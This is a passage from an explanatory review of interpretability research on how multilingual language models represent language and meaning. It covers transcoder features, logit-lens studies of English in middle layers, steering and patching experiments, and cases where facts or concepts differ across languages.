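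In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) asked whether shared features depend on English. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20 to 90 per cent of the text, and another model on only the other four languages. For each transcoder feature, they computed an entropy across languages much like the one for neurons. This entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model trained without English showed the same pattern.

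High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature carries shared meaning, since a feature for commas would also have high entropy. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the next word. In these graphs, clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers contributed to the model's predictions of particular words.

In the last layers, a few features were active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in one language. Replacing them with the corresponding features of another language moved the translated word up the model's ranking of predictions. Making it the top prediction usually required changing other features or searching for the right strength, so these few features do not contain everything needed to change the language.

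### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how such features work together. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The model had to complete "The opposite of 'small' is" and its French and Chinese translations, with each prompt ending in an opening quotation mark.

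The attribution graphs for the three prompts are very similar. At the word "small", "petit" or "小", features for small size become active. At the end of the prompt, the model activates features for antonyms, which affect the attention pattern and thereby activate features for largeness. Other features detect the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. In the French prompt, these features and the features for largeness together lead the model to output the French word for "large".

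Of the 27 features in the parts that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed minor contributions. The languages therefore share most of these features, but each feature's influence varies between prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graphs by changing features in Claude itself. The computation has three parts: the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language. They replaced one part at a time.

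| Part replaced | New features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym instead of antonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Hot instead of small | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Another language | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

The features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features began to change the answer at about four times their normal strength in all three languages, which suggests that the languages use much the same mechanism. The unnatural strength required also suggests that the researchers had found only part of that mechanism.

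This experiment addresses a limitation of the patching results of Dumas and colleagues, who could change language and concept separately, but partly because the two came from different tokens or arrived at different layers. In Claude, the language and operation features are both at the last token of the prompt, and replacing one leaves the other working. However, the language features act in earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't show that a single hidden state has two independent parts. It also tested only one pair of words, a very common one.

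To find out how widespread shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, with the largest gap in the middle layers and little gap in the first and last layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, and Anthropic puts its shared proportion at more than twice the smaller model's. Because the comparison covers only two models, it can't show how much of the difference comes from size and how much from training.

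Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap also grows with the length of the text. This growth might have been an artefact, because a longer text gives stray features more chances to become active in both languages. To check, the researchers compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first ones, whereas unrelated sentences shared fewer at the end. Both results suggest that the model builds a fuller representation of the content as it reads, though Anthropic presents them as preliminary.

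### What a replacement model can miss

The graphs describe a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for Claude's neurons. This model doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, so the researchers add error terms, which no one can interpret, to make up the difference on each prompt. The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from those successes.

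The replacement model also uses Claude's attention patterns without explaining how they arise. This matters for the antonym example because the step from "antonym" to "large" works by changing these patterns, so the graph leaves out the mechanism of arguably the most important step. The swaps are stronger evidence than the graphs because they changed the real model's output.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since applied the method to open models, and produced a graph for the French "petit" prompt in Gemma 2 2B. In their joint account of this work, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but transcoders break this helix into many separate features for particular combinations of digits.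 This happens because transcoders are trained to preserve information, but not distances or angles.

The same could happen to a language shift. One direction that separates French from English in every context might appear as several features, such as one for French quotation marks and another for the start of a French document. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so finding a general rule requires comparing many graphs.

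### English as the default output

Several of these methods find little that is specific to English. Tang and colleagues counted only 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top English feature that Wong and colleagues found was barely active, and removing the top two had almost no effect on English text. Harrasse and colleagues found fewer high-frequency features for dominant languages than for others.

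Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in models trained mostly on English, but their method may exaggerate the effect. Much of the vocabulary consists of English words and word pieces, so an English feature could well be active somewhere in every random sequence, and the filter would then discard it. The entropy method might have a similar bias, because English names and phrases occur in other languages' Wikipedias and make an English neuron look less specific to English.

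The graphs for Claude show a more direct advantage for English. The shared features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations. Other languages depend more on additional features that each promote a word in one language.

The features for English quotation marks have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English answer. They work mainly by suppressing other features that would promote the word for "large" in languages such as French and inhibit the English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. Their conclusion agrees with the experiment on models that answer questions about images. If the shared features act directly on English words, they must point partly towards the unembedding vectors of those words, even when the prompt and answer are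 both in French.

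## Why English words appear in the middle layers

If the features languages share point partly towards English words, applying the unembedding to a middle layer should produce English words even when neither the prompt nor the answer contains any. Researchers saw this in Llama 2 a year before Anthropic published its account of Claude, and many people took it to mean that such models "think in English". Whether they do matters for separating language from meaning, because a model whose concepts are all English could pass both the steering test and the averaging test.

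### The logit lens

The usual way to read a middle layer is the logit lens, which comes from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A model normally applies its unembedding only to the final hidden state. The logit lens applies it to the hidden state hⱼ after any layer j, as if that layer were the last:

P(y | hⱼ) ∝ exp(norm(hⱼ) · γ(y))

Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and norm is the rescaling the model always performs before the unembedding. The calculation is possible because hidden states have the same number of dimensions at every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation as setting to zero everything the later layers would have added. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer j.

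### Three phases in Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English. Chinese made up only 0.13 per cent, though out of two trillion tokens that is still 2.6 billion. They tested versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- In the translation task, the prompt gives four words with their translations and then a fifth word, such as French "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate into Chinese.
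- In the repetition task, the model only has to copy a word in the same language.
- In the cloze task, the model has to supply the word that is missing from a short definition.

At the last token of each prompt, they compared the probability of the correct word with that of its English translation. They focused on 139 Chinese words because each word and its translation are single tokens, so one probability per language is enough.

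In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability climbed slowly, overtook it and increased steeply in the last five layers. The prompt for "fleur" was in French and Chinese, but the middle layers favoured the English word "flower" before the final layer gave 花.

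The repetition task gave less clear results. The probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word, but in German, French and Russian the English word became probable first, even though the model only had to copy. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian words.

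For translation into Chinese with the 70-billion-parameter version, they describe three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how uncertain the lens's prediction is. Its maximum for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, so in the first phase the lens gives little more than a random guess. Token energy measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the unembedding vectors in general. It is the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between the hidden state and those vectors, divided by the typical cosine among the vectors themselves.

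The low token energy in the second phase led Wendler and colleagues to reject the simple idea that Llama 2 translates into English. Most of the hidden state points in directions that have little effect on which token the lens picks, so it must contain much more than the word "flower". They suggest that the middle layers work in a common language of "concepts that are biased toward English", which lie closer to English words because the model has seen so much English.

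However, token energy doesn't settle this, because a model that processed everything in English would also have to represent the context and the target language, which would lower the token energy too. The measure shows that the hidden state contains more than a word, but not whether the rest is specific to English.

### Three explanations

At least three explanations fit these results:

- Under the pivot explanation, the model translates the input into English, finds the answer in English and translates it back.
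- Under the shared-space explanation, the model represents meaning in the same way for all languages, but this representation leans towards the main language of its training. This is roughly Wendler's view.
- Under the probe explanation, the lean makes no difference to the model, and English words appear because the logit lens favours them.

A small calculation shows how English can appear without translation. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "flower", with the unembedding vector (5.5, 1), and 花, with (5, −1). The first number represents the strength of the concept and the second represents the language. The first number is slightly larger for "flower", which is plausible for a model trained mostly on English.

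| Hidden state | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 11 | 10 | 73% |
| (2, −0.4) | 10.6 | 10.4 | 55% |
| (2, 0.5) | 11.5 | 9.5 | 88% |
| (2, −3) | 8 | 13 | 0.7% |

The lens decodes the first two hidden states as English, although the first has no language component and the second leans slightly towards Chinese. In the third, the English component makes up only 6 per cent of the squared length but raises the probability of "flower" to 88 per cent. If the last layers then move the state to (2, −3), the lens shows a switch from English to Chinese. This sequence can occur without the model forming the English word first. A similar bias arises in the additive model if the overall mean m has a larger dot product with English tokens than with others.

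Words that are ambiguous in English could help distinguish the pivot explanation from the shared-space explanation. French has "écorce" for the bark of a tree and "aboiement" for the bark of a dog, and German also has two words. A model that translated from French to German through the English word "bark" alone would tend to confuse the two meanings, but this confusion would not be expected in a model with a shared space.

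### Models that saw less English

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters each. Only 0.1 per cent of Llama 2's training text was Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the answer had to be in Japanese, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured English, while those of Swallow gave noticeable probability to both languages. The middle layers of LLM-jp favoured Japanese, and English was nearly absent from them in the repetition and cloze tasks.

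Zhong and colleagues also had LLM-jp answer in French and Chinese, which were not officially part of its training data. Its middle layers favoured English when the answer was in French and Japanese when it was in Chinese. They conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target. Swallow was an exception when translating between French and Chinese, because Japanese was more probable when the target was French than when it was Chinese.

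*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, added models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic. Models with a balanced training mix mostly used the language they specialised in in their middle layers. Most models that began as English models and were then trained further still relied mainly on English.

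The paper also includes questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the highest mountain in "our country". In its illustration, the middle layers of Llama favour Mount McKinley when the question is in Japanese, and only the last layers give Mount Fuji. The Japanese models favour Mount Fuji from the start. This differs from favouring an English word over its Japanese equivalent, because "flower" and 花 mean the same thing, while McKinley and Fuji are different answers. It could come from a pivot through English or from a shared representation in which "our country" is most often the United States.

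The pattern reverses in Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that when this model processes English text, its middle layers are closer to Chinese tokens. For BLOOM, a multilingual model with a fairly balanced training mix, the paper found no dominant language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning.

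The lens works badly on BLOOM, so its results are poor evidence that the model's concepts belong to no language. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the token the lens ranks first is often the input token. Comparing hidden states directly gives better evidence. Wu and colleagues did this with 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs and found that translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. They found this in BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Baichuan-2.

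Multilingual training doesn't always remove the lean towards English. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 on 54 translation tasks. When it translated from English to Chinese, its middle and later layers also favoured some Japanese words. More languages were active in Aya 23 than in Llama 3.1 8B, but English was still the strongest.

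These comparisons rule out the idea that English is special. A model could still use a pivot by translating everything into Japanese or Chinese instead. The probe explanation also remains possible, because the unembedding learns from the same text as the rest of the model, so in a Japanese model the lens may favour Japanese words. Zhong's method of scoring words adds another bias. It multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens, which lowers the scores of languages whose words need more tokens.

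### Nouns and verbs, but not "the"

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied what happens while a model writes ordinary sentences, which single-word tasks can't show. They had each of four models write 720 sentences, then applied the logit lens to the model's layers to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B.

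Nouns and verbs often appeared in English in the middle layers before the model wrote them in the output language. Articles, prepositions and conjunctions seldom did in Llama and Aya. In one French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in Llama's layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but the English for "du" and "le" did not appear. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" (to grow), so the model may choose some content words in advance.

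This pattern fits poorly with the strong form of the pivot explanation, because an English sentence would also contain articles and prepositions. It fits better with the idea that models represent content words in a shared space and handle grammar separately for each language. Mathewson's results for NLLB-200 are consistent with this idea, since pronouns and pointing words agreed less well across languages than most nouns did.

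The counts need some caution because a word is included if its English equivalent appears at any of the layers examined, which gives it many chances to be counted. Also, "du" ("of the") has no one-word English equivalent to look for. The measure covers only English, so it can't show how often German words appear while a model is writing French.

Schut and colleagues attribute the low figure for Aya to its more multilingual training. They note that this can't explain the difference between Mixtral and Llama in French and German, which were well represented in both models' training data. They suggest that model size may also matter.

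### Steering with English words

To test whether a model uses what the logit lens shows, Wu and colleagues tried to change its output. They subtracted Llama 3's middle-layer hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as vectors made from "Bueno" and "Malo" or their Chinese equivalents, with little loss of fluency or relevance.

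Schut and colleagues got a different result with vectors for 72 topic words. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the space were universal, vectors from every language would work equally well.

The additive model makes this disagreement easier to interpret. The difference between two words in the same language l is

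e(good,l) − e(bad,l) = k(good) − k(bad) + r(good,l) − r(bad,l).

The language vector cancels out of the steering vector, so without the remainders r, every language would give the same steering vector. Any advantage for English must therefore come from the remainders. They could reflect a real bias towards English, but they also contain noise, and a model trained on far more English may represent English words with less noise. Equal results across languages wouldn't rule out English as a pivot either, because if the middle layers had already turned "Bueno" into "Good", the Spanish vector would be the same as the English one.

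Another experiment by Schut and colleagues gives better evidence about whether the models have a default language. They mixed the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch. The models answered correctly about as often as they did in the two original languages, and the mixing mainly changed the language of the answer, as the additive model predicts. The models also tended to answer in English. This preference isn't a product of the logit lens, because the later layers ran as usual in this experiment.

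Wu and colleagues extended their idea of a shared "semantic hub" to data that isn't in any human language. In expressions such as "4=1+3", they added a vector made from English number words to make Llama write 2 in place of 3. At the best strengths, the model wrote the smaller number in over 90 per cent of cases and then added "+1" to make the sum correct, so it had evidently used the changed number in its calculation. In Python lists, where the next token would be another item, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the word "and". The model probably represents something like "another item follows", for which "and" is the nearest word, rather than translating a list of numbers into an English sentence.

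In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to look for an English default in Gemma 3 4B. They gave the model prompts that asked for translations into other languages and replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a prompt that asked for English. At around layer 16 of 34, this switched 68 to 94 per cent of answers to English, depending on the language pair. The result was almost the same whether the copied state came from the same sentence, a different one or an average over many. The content of the source sentence began to transfer one layer later. When the copied state came from a prompt that asked for a language other than English, the switch mostly happened at layers 22 to 24 and worked much less often.

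Qian and Scherrer interpret this as a default English signal that comes before the content and well before the final choice of language. They found the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment shows that English is unusually easy to impose in the middle layers, and that one fixed vector is enough to do it. It is weaker evidence that the model would have tended toward English without the patch.

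### Neurons that six languages share

Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) that newer models rely less on English. They studied 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. They call any row or column of a parameter matrix a "neuron". A neuron belongs to a language if setting it to zero changes the model's output by more than a threshold for every test sentence in that language. It is "shared" if it belongs to all six languages and "exclusive" if it belongs to some but not all.

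Each group made up roughly 0.3 per cent of all neurons. Later models had more shared neurons relative to exclusive ones, and this ratio rose with their scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and maths. To compare how much the two groups matter, Chen and colleagues switched off each in turn and measured the rise in perplexity:

importance = (rise per shared neuron) / (rise per exclusive neuron)

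A value above 1 means a shared neuron matters more than an exclusive one, and newer models tended to have higher values. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons have begun to support abstract thought that isn't tied to any language.

The conclusion goes further than the measurements, which are evidence of growing overlap between languages but don't show whether the common part is neutral. An "exclusive" neuron may be used for five of the six languages, and a shared one may only keep hidden states within a normal range. And if a model translated everything into English, the neurons that processed the English would also be shared.

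Within model series, the ratio and the test scores had an average correlation of 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some series contain only three models of similar size, and any two quantities that both rise across three data points have a correlation of at least 0.5.

### Three probes on the same hidden states

Most of the evidence for English in the middle layers depends on the logit lens, so it matters whether other methods give the same result. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with two other probes on up to 12 models and 27 languages.

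Another was the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues designed to correct the faults of the logit lens. In the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B, they found that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. At most layers, this bias was about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits. Models can also represent the same feature in different directions at different layers, while the unembedding fits only the last. The tuned lens therefore applies a learned correction first:

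TunedLens(hⱼ) = LogitLens(Aⱼhⱼ + bⱼ)

Each layer has its own matrix Aⱼ and vector bⱼ, and training adjusts them until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

The remaining probe, a Gaussian mixture, doesn't use the vocabulary. At each layer, it describes the hidden states of each language by a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean and spread. For a new hidden state h, the probability of language l is

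P(l | h) = p(h | l) / Σ p(h | l′),

where p(h | l) is the density of language l's cloud at h and the sum runs over all the languages. Bayazit and colleagues fitted the clouds to at most 100 texts per language.

The first experiment applied the logit lens to single-word translations in which English was neither the source nor the target. The English word often kept a high probability in Llama 2 7B. Its probability was lower in Aya 23 8B and lower still in Apertus 8B, where the target language overtook English at an earlier layer. The models' accuracy on a multilingual exam benchmark rose in the same order, from 28 to 40 to 53 per cent.

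They then used exam questions in ten languages other than English. Halfway through each question, they produced short continuations from the middle layers with the two lenses, and a separate classifier identified the language of each one. They applied the Gaussian mixture to hidden states from the same positions.

The logit lens showed the most English in the hidden states. The tuned lens and the mixture mostly favoured the language of the question. The difference was especially large in Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, while the mixture already favoured the question's language. In Apertus, both probes showed little English.

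Bayazit and colleagues also compared the two kinds of probe during training, using ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2 7B and Apertus 8B, and found that the mixture and the logit lens seldom agreed on the dominant language. The subject of the questions and instruction tuning both made little difference, although the researchers had expected instruction tuning to increase the share of English. They conclude that the probes measure different aspects of multilingual processing. As they acknowledge, nobody knows the true internal language of a hidden state, so the comparison can't show which probe is right.

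### What each probe can miss

The logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that lines up with the unembedding vectors. If the toy hidden state (2, 0) had a third coordinate where both tokens' unembedding vectors were zero, that coordinate could be 8 or 80 without changing the probability of "flower". The lens is also least reliable in early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers for this reason. It treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output. Open-ended continuations may add a further bias towards English, because so much of the vocabulary is English.

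The tuned lens has nearly the opposite problem, because it shows the language the model is going to write even when the concept itself is closer to English. Suppose that a third coordinate of −1 means the answer should be in Chinese. The logit lens decodes (2, 0, −1) as "flower". A tuned lens can learn to add three times the third coordinate to the second, which turns the vector into (2, −3, −1), and it then decodes this as 花 with a probability above 99 per cent. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

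The Gaussian mixture can't confirm a pivot at all. It learns where French text lies at a given layer, and whatever the model does to French text there becomes part of what the probe calls French. Suppose the clouds describe the hidden states accurately, and let f be the density for French and g the density for English. With only these two languages, the average probability of English for French text is

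∫ f g / (f + g) ≤ ½.

The two sides are equal only if the clouds are identical. So even if a model turned every French sentence into its exact English counterpart, the mixture would be half French and half English. If the model left a small trace of French, the mixture could be nearly all French. Martins and Dunn's distances likewise identified a sentence's language however small the language vectors were. A low share of English in the mixture is therefore weak evidence against a pivot.

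Of the three explanations, a shared space that leans towards the main training language fits the evidence best. The dominant language in the middle layers changes with the training mix, and grammatical words often don't pass through English. Dumas and colleagues' patching experiments also show that models can use a concept averaged over several languages. The probe explanation is partly right, because the logit lens can turn a slight lean into a high probability. But it can't account for all the evidence, because mixed hidden states tend to produce English answers and Claude's shared features act more directly on English words. Some models may still use a pivot language for some words, particularly nouns and verbs in models trained mostly on English.

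Newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer show a similar lean towards English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these models' internal predictions develop in much the same way in every language and broadly align with English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) examined a version of Qwen3 8B trained to reason in Japanese even when the question was in English. Through the logit lens, its balance of English and non-English tokens was close to the original model's in most layers. The two differed clearly only in the last few layers, where the original shifted to English and the Japanese version didn't.

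## Where language and meaning fail to separate

About 30 per cent of the variance in NLLB-200's hidden states belongs neither to the concept components nor to the language vectors, and studying a single model isn't enough to determine how much of that remainder is noise. Training the same model again with a different random seed gives a baseline, because two copies trained on the same kind of text should differ only by chance. A difference larger than this baseline needs another explanation.

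### How a second language changes English concepts

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used this baseline in *Double Trouble* to test whether learning another language changes what a model learns about English. They trained 40 generative models from scratch, each with 310 million parameters, 12 layers and the same tokenizer. The main comparisons pair a model that learned only English with one that learned English and one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

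Their example is "wedding dress". Brides in China traditionally wear red, for instance, so a model that has also read Chinese might place the English phrase nearer to "red" than an English-only model does. To measure such changes, they took the direction from "white" to "red" in each model, scaled it to length 1, and computed its dot product with the hidden state of each concept. They did this for 1,000 English concepts and 50 contrasts, including rice–bread and individualism–collectivism. If x and u are a concept and a contrast in one model, and x′ and u′ are the same concept and contrast in another, the models' disagreement is the average over all concepts of

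|x · u − x′ · u′|.

The table shows how far this disagreement exceeded the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds, taking the median over the eight languages.

| What the two models had in common | Excess | Seed baseline | Excess / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
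| Total training, same documents | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| Total training, different documents | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons, but the movement of English concepts that a second language adds is much smaller than the baseline movement from a change of seed alone. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of English-only models for each length of training. The standard deviation of the pairs' disagreement was 0.18 for the shorter training and 0.30 for the longer. With equal amounts of English, the excess is therefore no larger than the ordinary spread between seeds. If the three pairs agreed unusually well, all 16 comparisons that use them would look positive. Each bilingual model also had only one seed.

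The controls don't show whether another language matters more than any other extra material would. The bilingual model is trained either on the same amount of English as the other model but for twice as long, or for the same time but on half as much English. A model trained on computer code, for example, for the same number of extra steps would help to answer this question.

Before comparing two models, Mukherjee and colleagues aligned them with a rotation fitted on 3,000 common English words, none of which were among the 1,000 test concepts. But the rotation can't affect this measure, because rotating a concept and a contrast together leaves their dot product unchanged. This is why the average excess was 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to token vectors or to hidden states. So the result doesn't depend on a good alignment, and getting the same result after alignment isn't extra evidence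 for it.

The excess was largest in the middle layers, even when all vectors were scaled to the same length. It was only 0.014 for the token vectors, before the first layer, but the baseline was also much smaller there. As a share of the baseline, the excess was about 11 per cent for token vectors and 14 per cent for hidden states, so the layers add less to the effect than the raw figures suggest.

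The effect isn't specific to culture, so the wedding dress is a slightly misleading example. Physical words such as names of body parts, which the researchers included as a control, had an average excess of 0.483, higher than the average for the 1,000 main concepts. The experiment also didn't test whether the effect changes what the models write.

Comparing a multilingual model with monolingual ones can detect a change that affects both languages at once, which a comparison within one model can't. Suppose that white is 0 and red is 1, and that "wedding dress" sits at 0.1 in an English-only model and its Chinese equivalent at 0.9 in a Chinese-only one. A bilingual model might put the phrase at 0.5 in both languages. An additive model would then fit the bilingual model's values perfectly, with no interaction between language and concept. Yet the phrase has moved by 0.4 in each language, because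 the shared concept component is a compromise between the two. So a clean separation inside a multilingual model doesn't mean that each language has kept the meanings it would have had on its own.

### Concepts without an exact counterpart

Some expressions may have no counterpart in another language for a language shift to produce. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue this for honorifics, for pragmatic markers (words that manage a conversation more than they describe anything), and for words whose meaning has changed over time. Their main example is Mandarin 辛苦了 (xīnkǔ le), literally something like "that was hard work". It has four social uses, and always translating it as "good job" loses the differences between them.

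They represent an expression by its usage cloud, which is the set of its hidden states in many sentences from one language and one period. A good translation should then correspond to a map from one cloud to the other that meets two conditions:

- It takes the centre of the first cloud to within a distance ε of the centre of the second.
- It roughly preserves which uses are close to which, so that their neighbour rankings change by less than δ on average.

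A pair of expressions is unalignable if no map meets both conditions.

Any two clouds satisfy the definition as written. If μ(A) and μ(B) are the centres of the two clouds, adding μ(B) − μ(A) to every point of the first moves its centre exactly onto the other and leaves all distances within the cloud unchanged, which meets both conditions. This is just a language shift for a single expression. Hsieh and Lian presumably mean that every use must land on an actual use in the other language. That would rule out the simple shift, but whether two clouds met the definition would then depend on which sentences the researchers had collected. The conditions also don't require a respectful use to land on a respectful one.

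The in-principle argument doesn't need this definition. Some languages have evidentials, which are grammatical forms that mark whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it. One English sentence then has two translations into such a language, and adding a fixed shift to its hidden state can produce at most one of them, however much text the model is trained on. Context may settle which translation is right, but then the missing information comes from the context rather than the shift.

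Such cases are less clearly evidence against a shared space. A model could represent the source of the speaker's knowledge along a dimension that all languages share, with English sentences near the middle, and translation would still not be one-to-one.

Hsieh and Lian support the argument with data about whole languages, not data about honorifics. In one evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences for each of 204 languages. For translation out of English, language family accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in quality, as did the amount of resources available for the language. Script accounted for 17 per cent, which was not statistically significant. But related languages often have similar amounts of text, so separate analyses of family and resources can't tell their effects apart.

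They also cite scores on linguistics olympiad puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.55 on Indo-European languages and 0.29 on Papuan ones. They read this as consistent with the model doing worse on structurally unfamiliar languages. But the model did best, at 0.70, on language isolates, which fits their reading poorly because isolates have no known relatives.

### Yami in nine models

A case study examines Yami, an endangered Austronesian language from Orchid Island, off Taiwan, where about 5,000 Tao people live. The study tests whether researchers can use a pattern visible in a model's activations.

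In all nine models examined, the three languages whose patterns of neuron activation were most like Yami's were Austronesian. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the cosine similarity with Yami was 0.89 for Cebuano, Filipino and Malagasy, against 0.77 for Mandarin and 0.76 for English. But ancestry may not be the reason, and the activations may be similar partly because the models are poor at all of these languages. Across 16 languages, distance from Yami had a correlation of 0.88 with the logarithm of the amount of web text in each language, and Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, which are not Austronesian, were as close to Yami as some Austronesian languages were.

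Hsieh and Lian then trained the models to translate between Yami and Chinese. One version updated only the attention layers and at most 1 per cent of the neurons, selected with the entropy method of Tang and colleagues. Another updated the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On the most direct test, updating the selected neurons scored an average of 0.29 BLEU higher than updating random ones, but the interval included zero (−0.82 to 1.24). Updating without any restriction worked clearly better than either.

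Nine models are too few to show that selected and random neurons are equally good. Most of the learning may also have happened in the attention layers, which the researchers trained in every version. In several other tests, they trained the models on Yami with Filipino or English. Those models' translations from Yami into Chinese mostly scored zero whichever neurons the researchers had chosen, so ties in these tests can't show whether the choice of neurons matters.

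Hsieh and Lian describe the result as a gap between what a model encodes and what an intervention can use. The result also fits the separation of language from meaning quite well. If the selected neurons only mark which language a text is in, training them should not teach a model what Yami words mean. Hsieh and Lian mention this explanation, but their experiments neither confirm nor exclude it.

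### Facts that a model knows in only some languages

Factual questions are a more practical test. The capital of Canada is the same in every language, so a model that separates language from meaning should name it correctly in all of them or in none. Models often answer such questions correctly in some languages but not in others.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced how three multilingual models produce correct answers in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They ran a model on an English prompt such as "France's capital is" and copied the hidden state at the last token into a Spanish prompt about France's official language. When they copied the state at middle layers, two generative models, XGLM and EuroLLM, often answered "París". The state evidently carried the relation "capital of" but not yet the choice of English. At later layers it also carried the output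 language, and at still later layers the answer.

The study concludes that the subject and the relation are largely independent of language, but the step that retrieves the answer depends on language. In the third model, mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers, so the method couldn't separate them. The study used only facts that the models got right, so it shows where failures could arise but not where they do.

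In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied failures using 2,619 facts in up to 12 languages. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 7B favoured "Ottawa" in its middle layers, according to the logit lens, but answered 多伦多 (Toronto). This was typical of facts that the model knew in English but got wrong in another language. The right answer began to rise in rank around layer 12 of 32, but a wrong answer overtook it from about layer 28, as the model switched to the output language. The small model BLOOM-560M switched at about layer 19.

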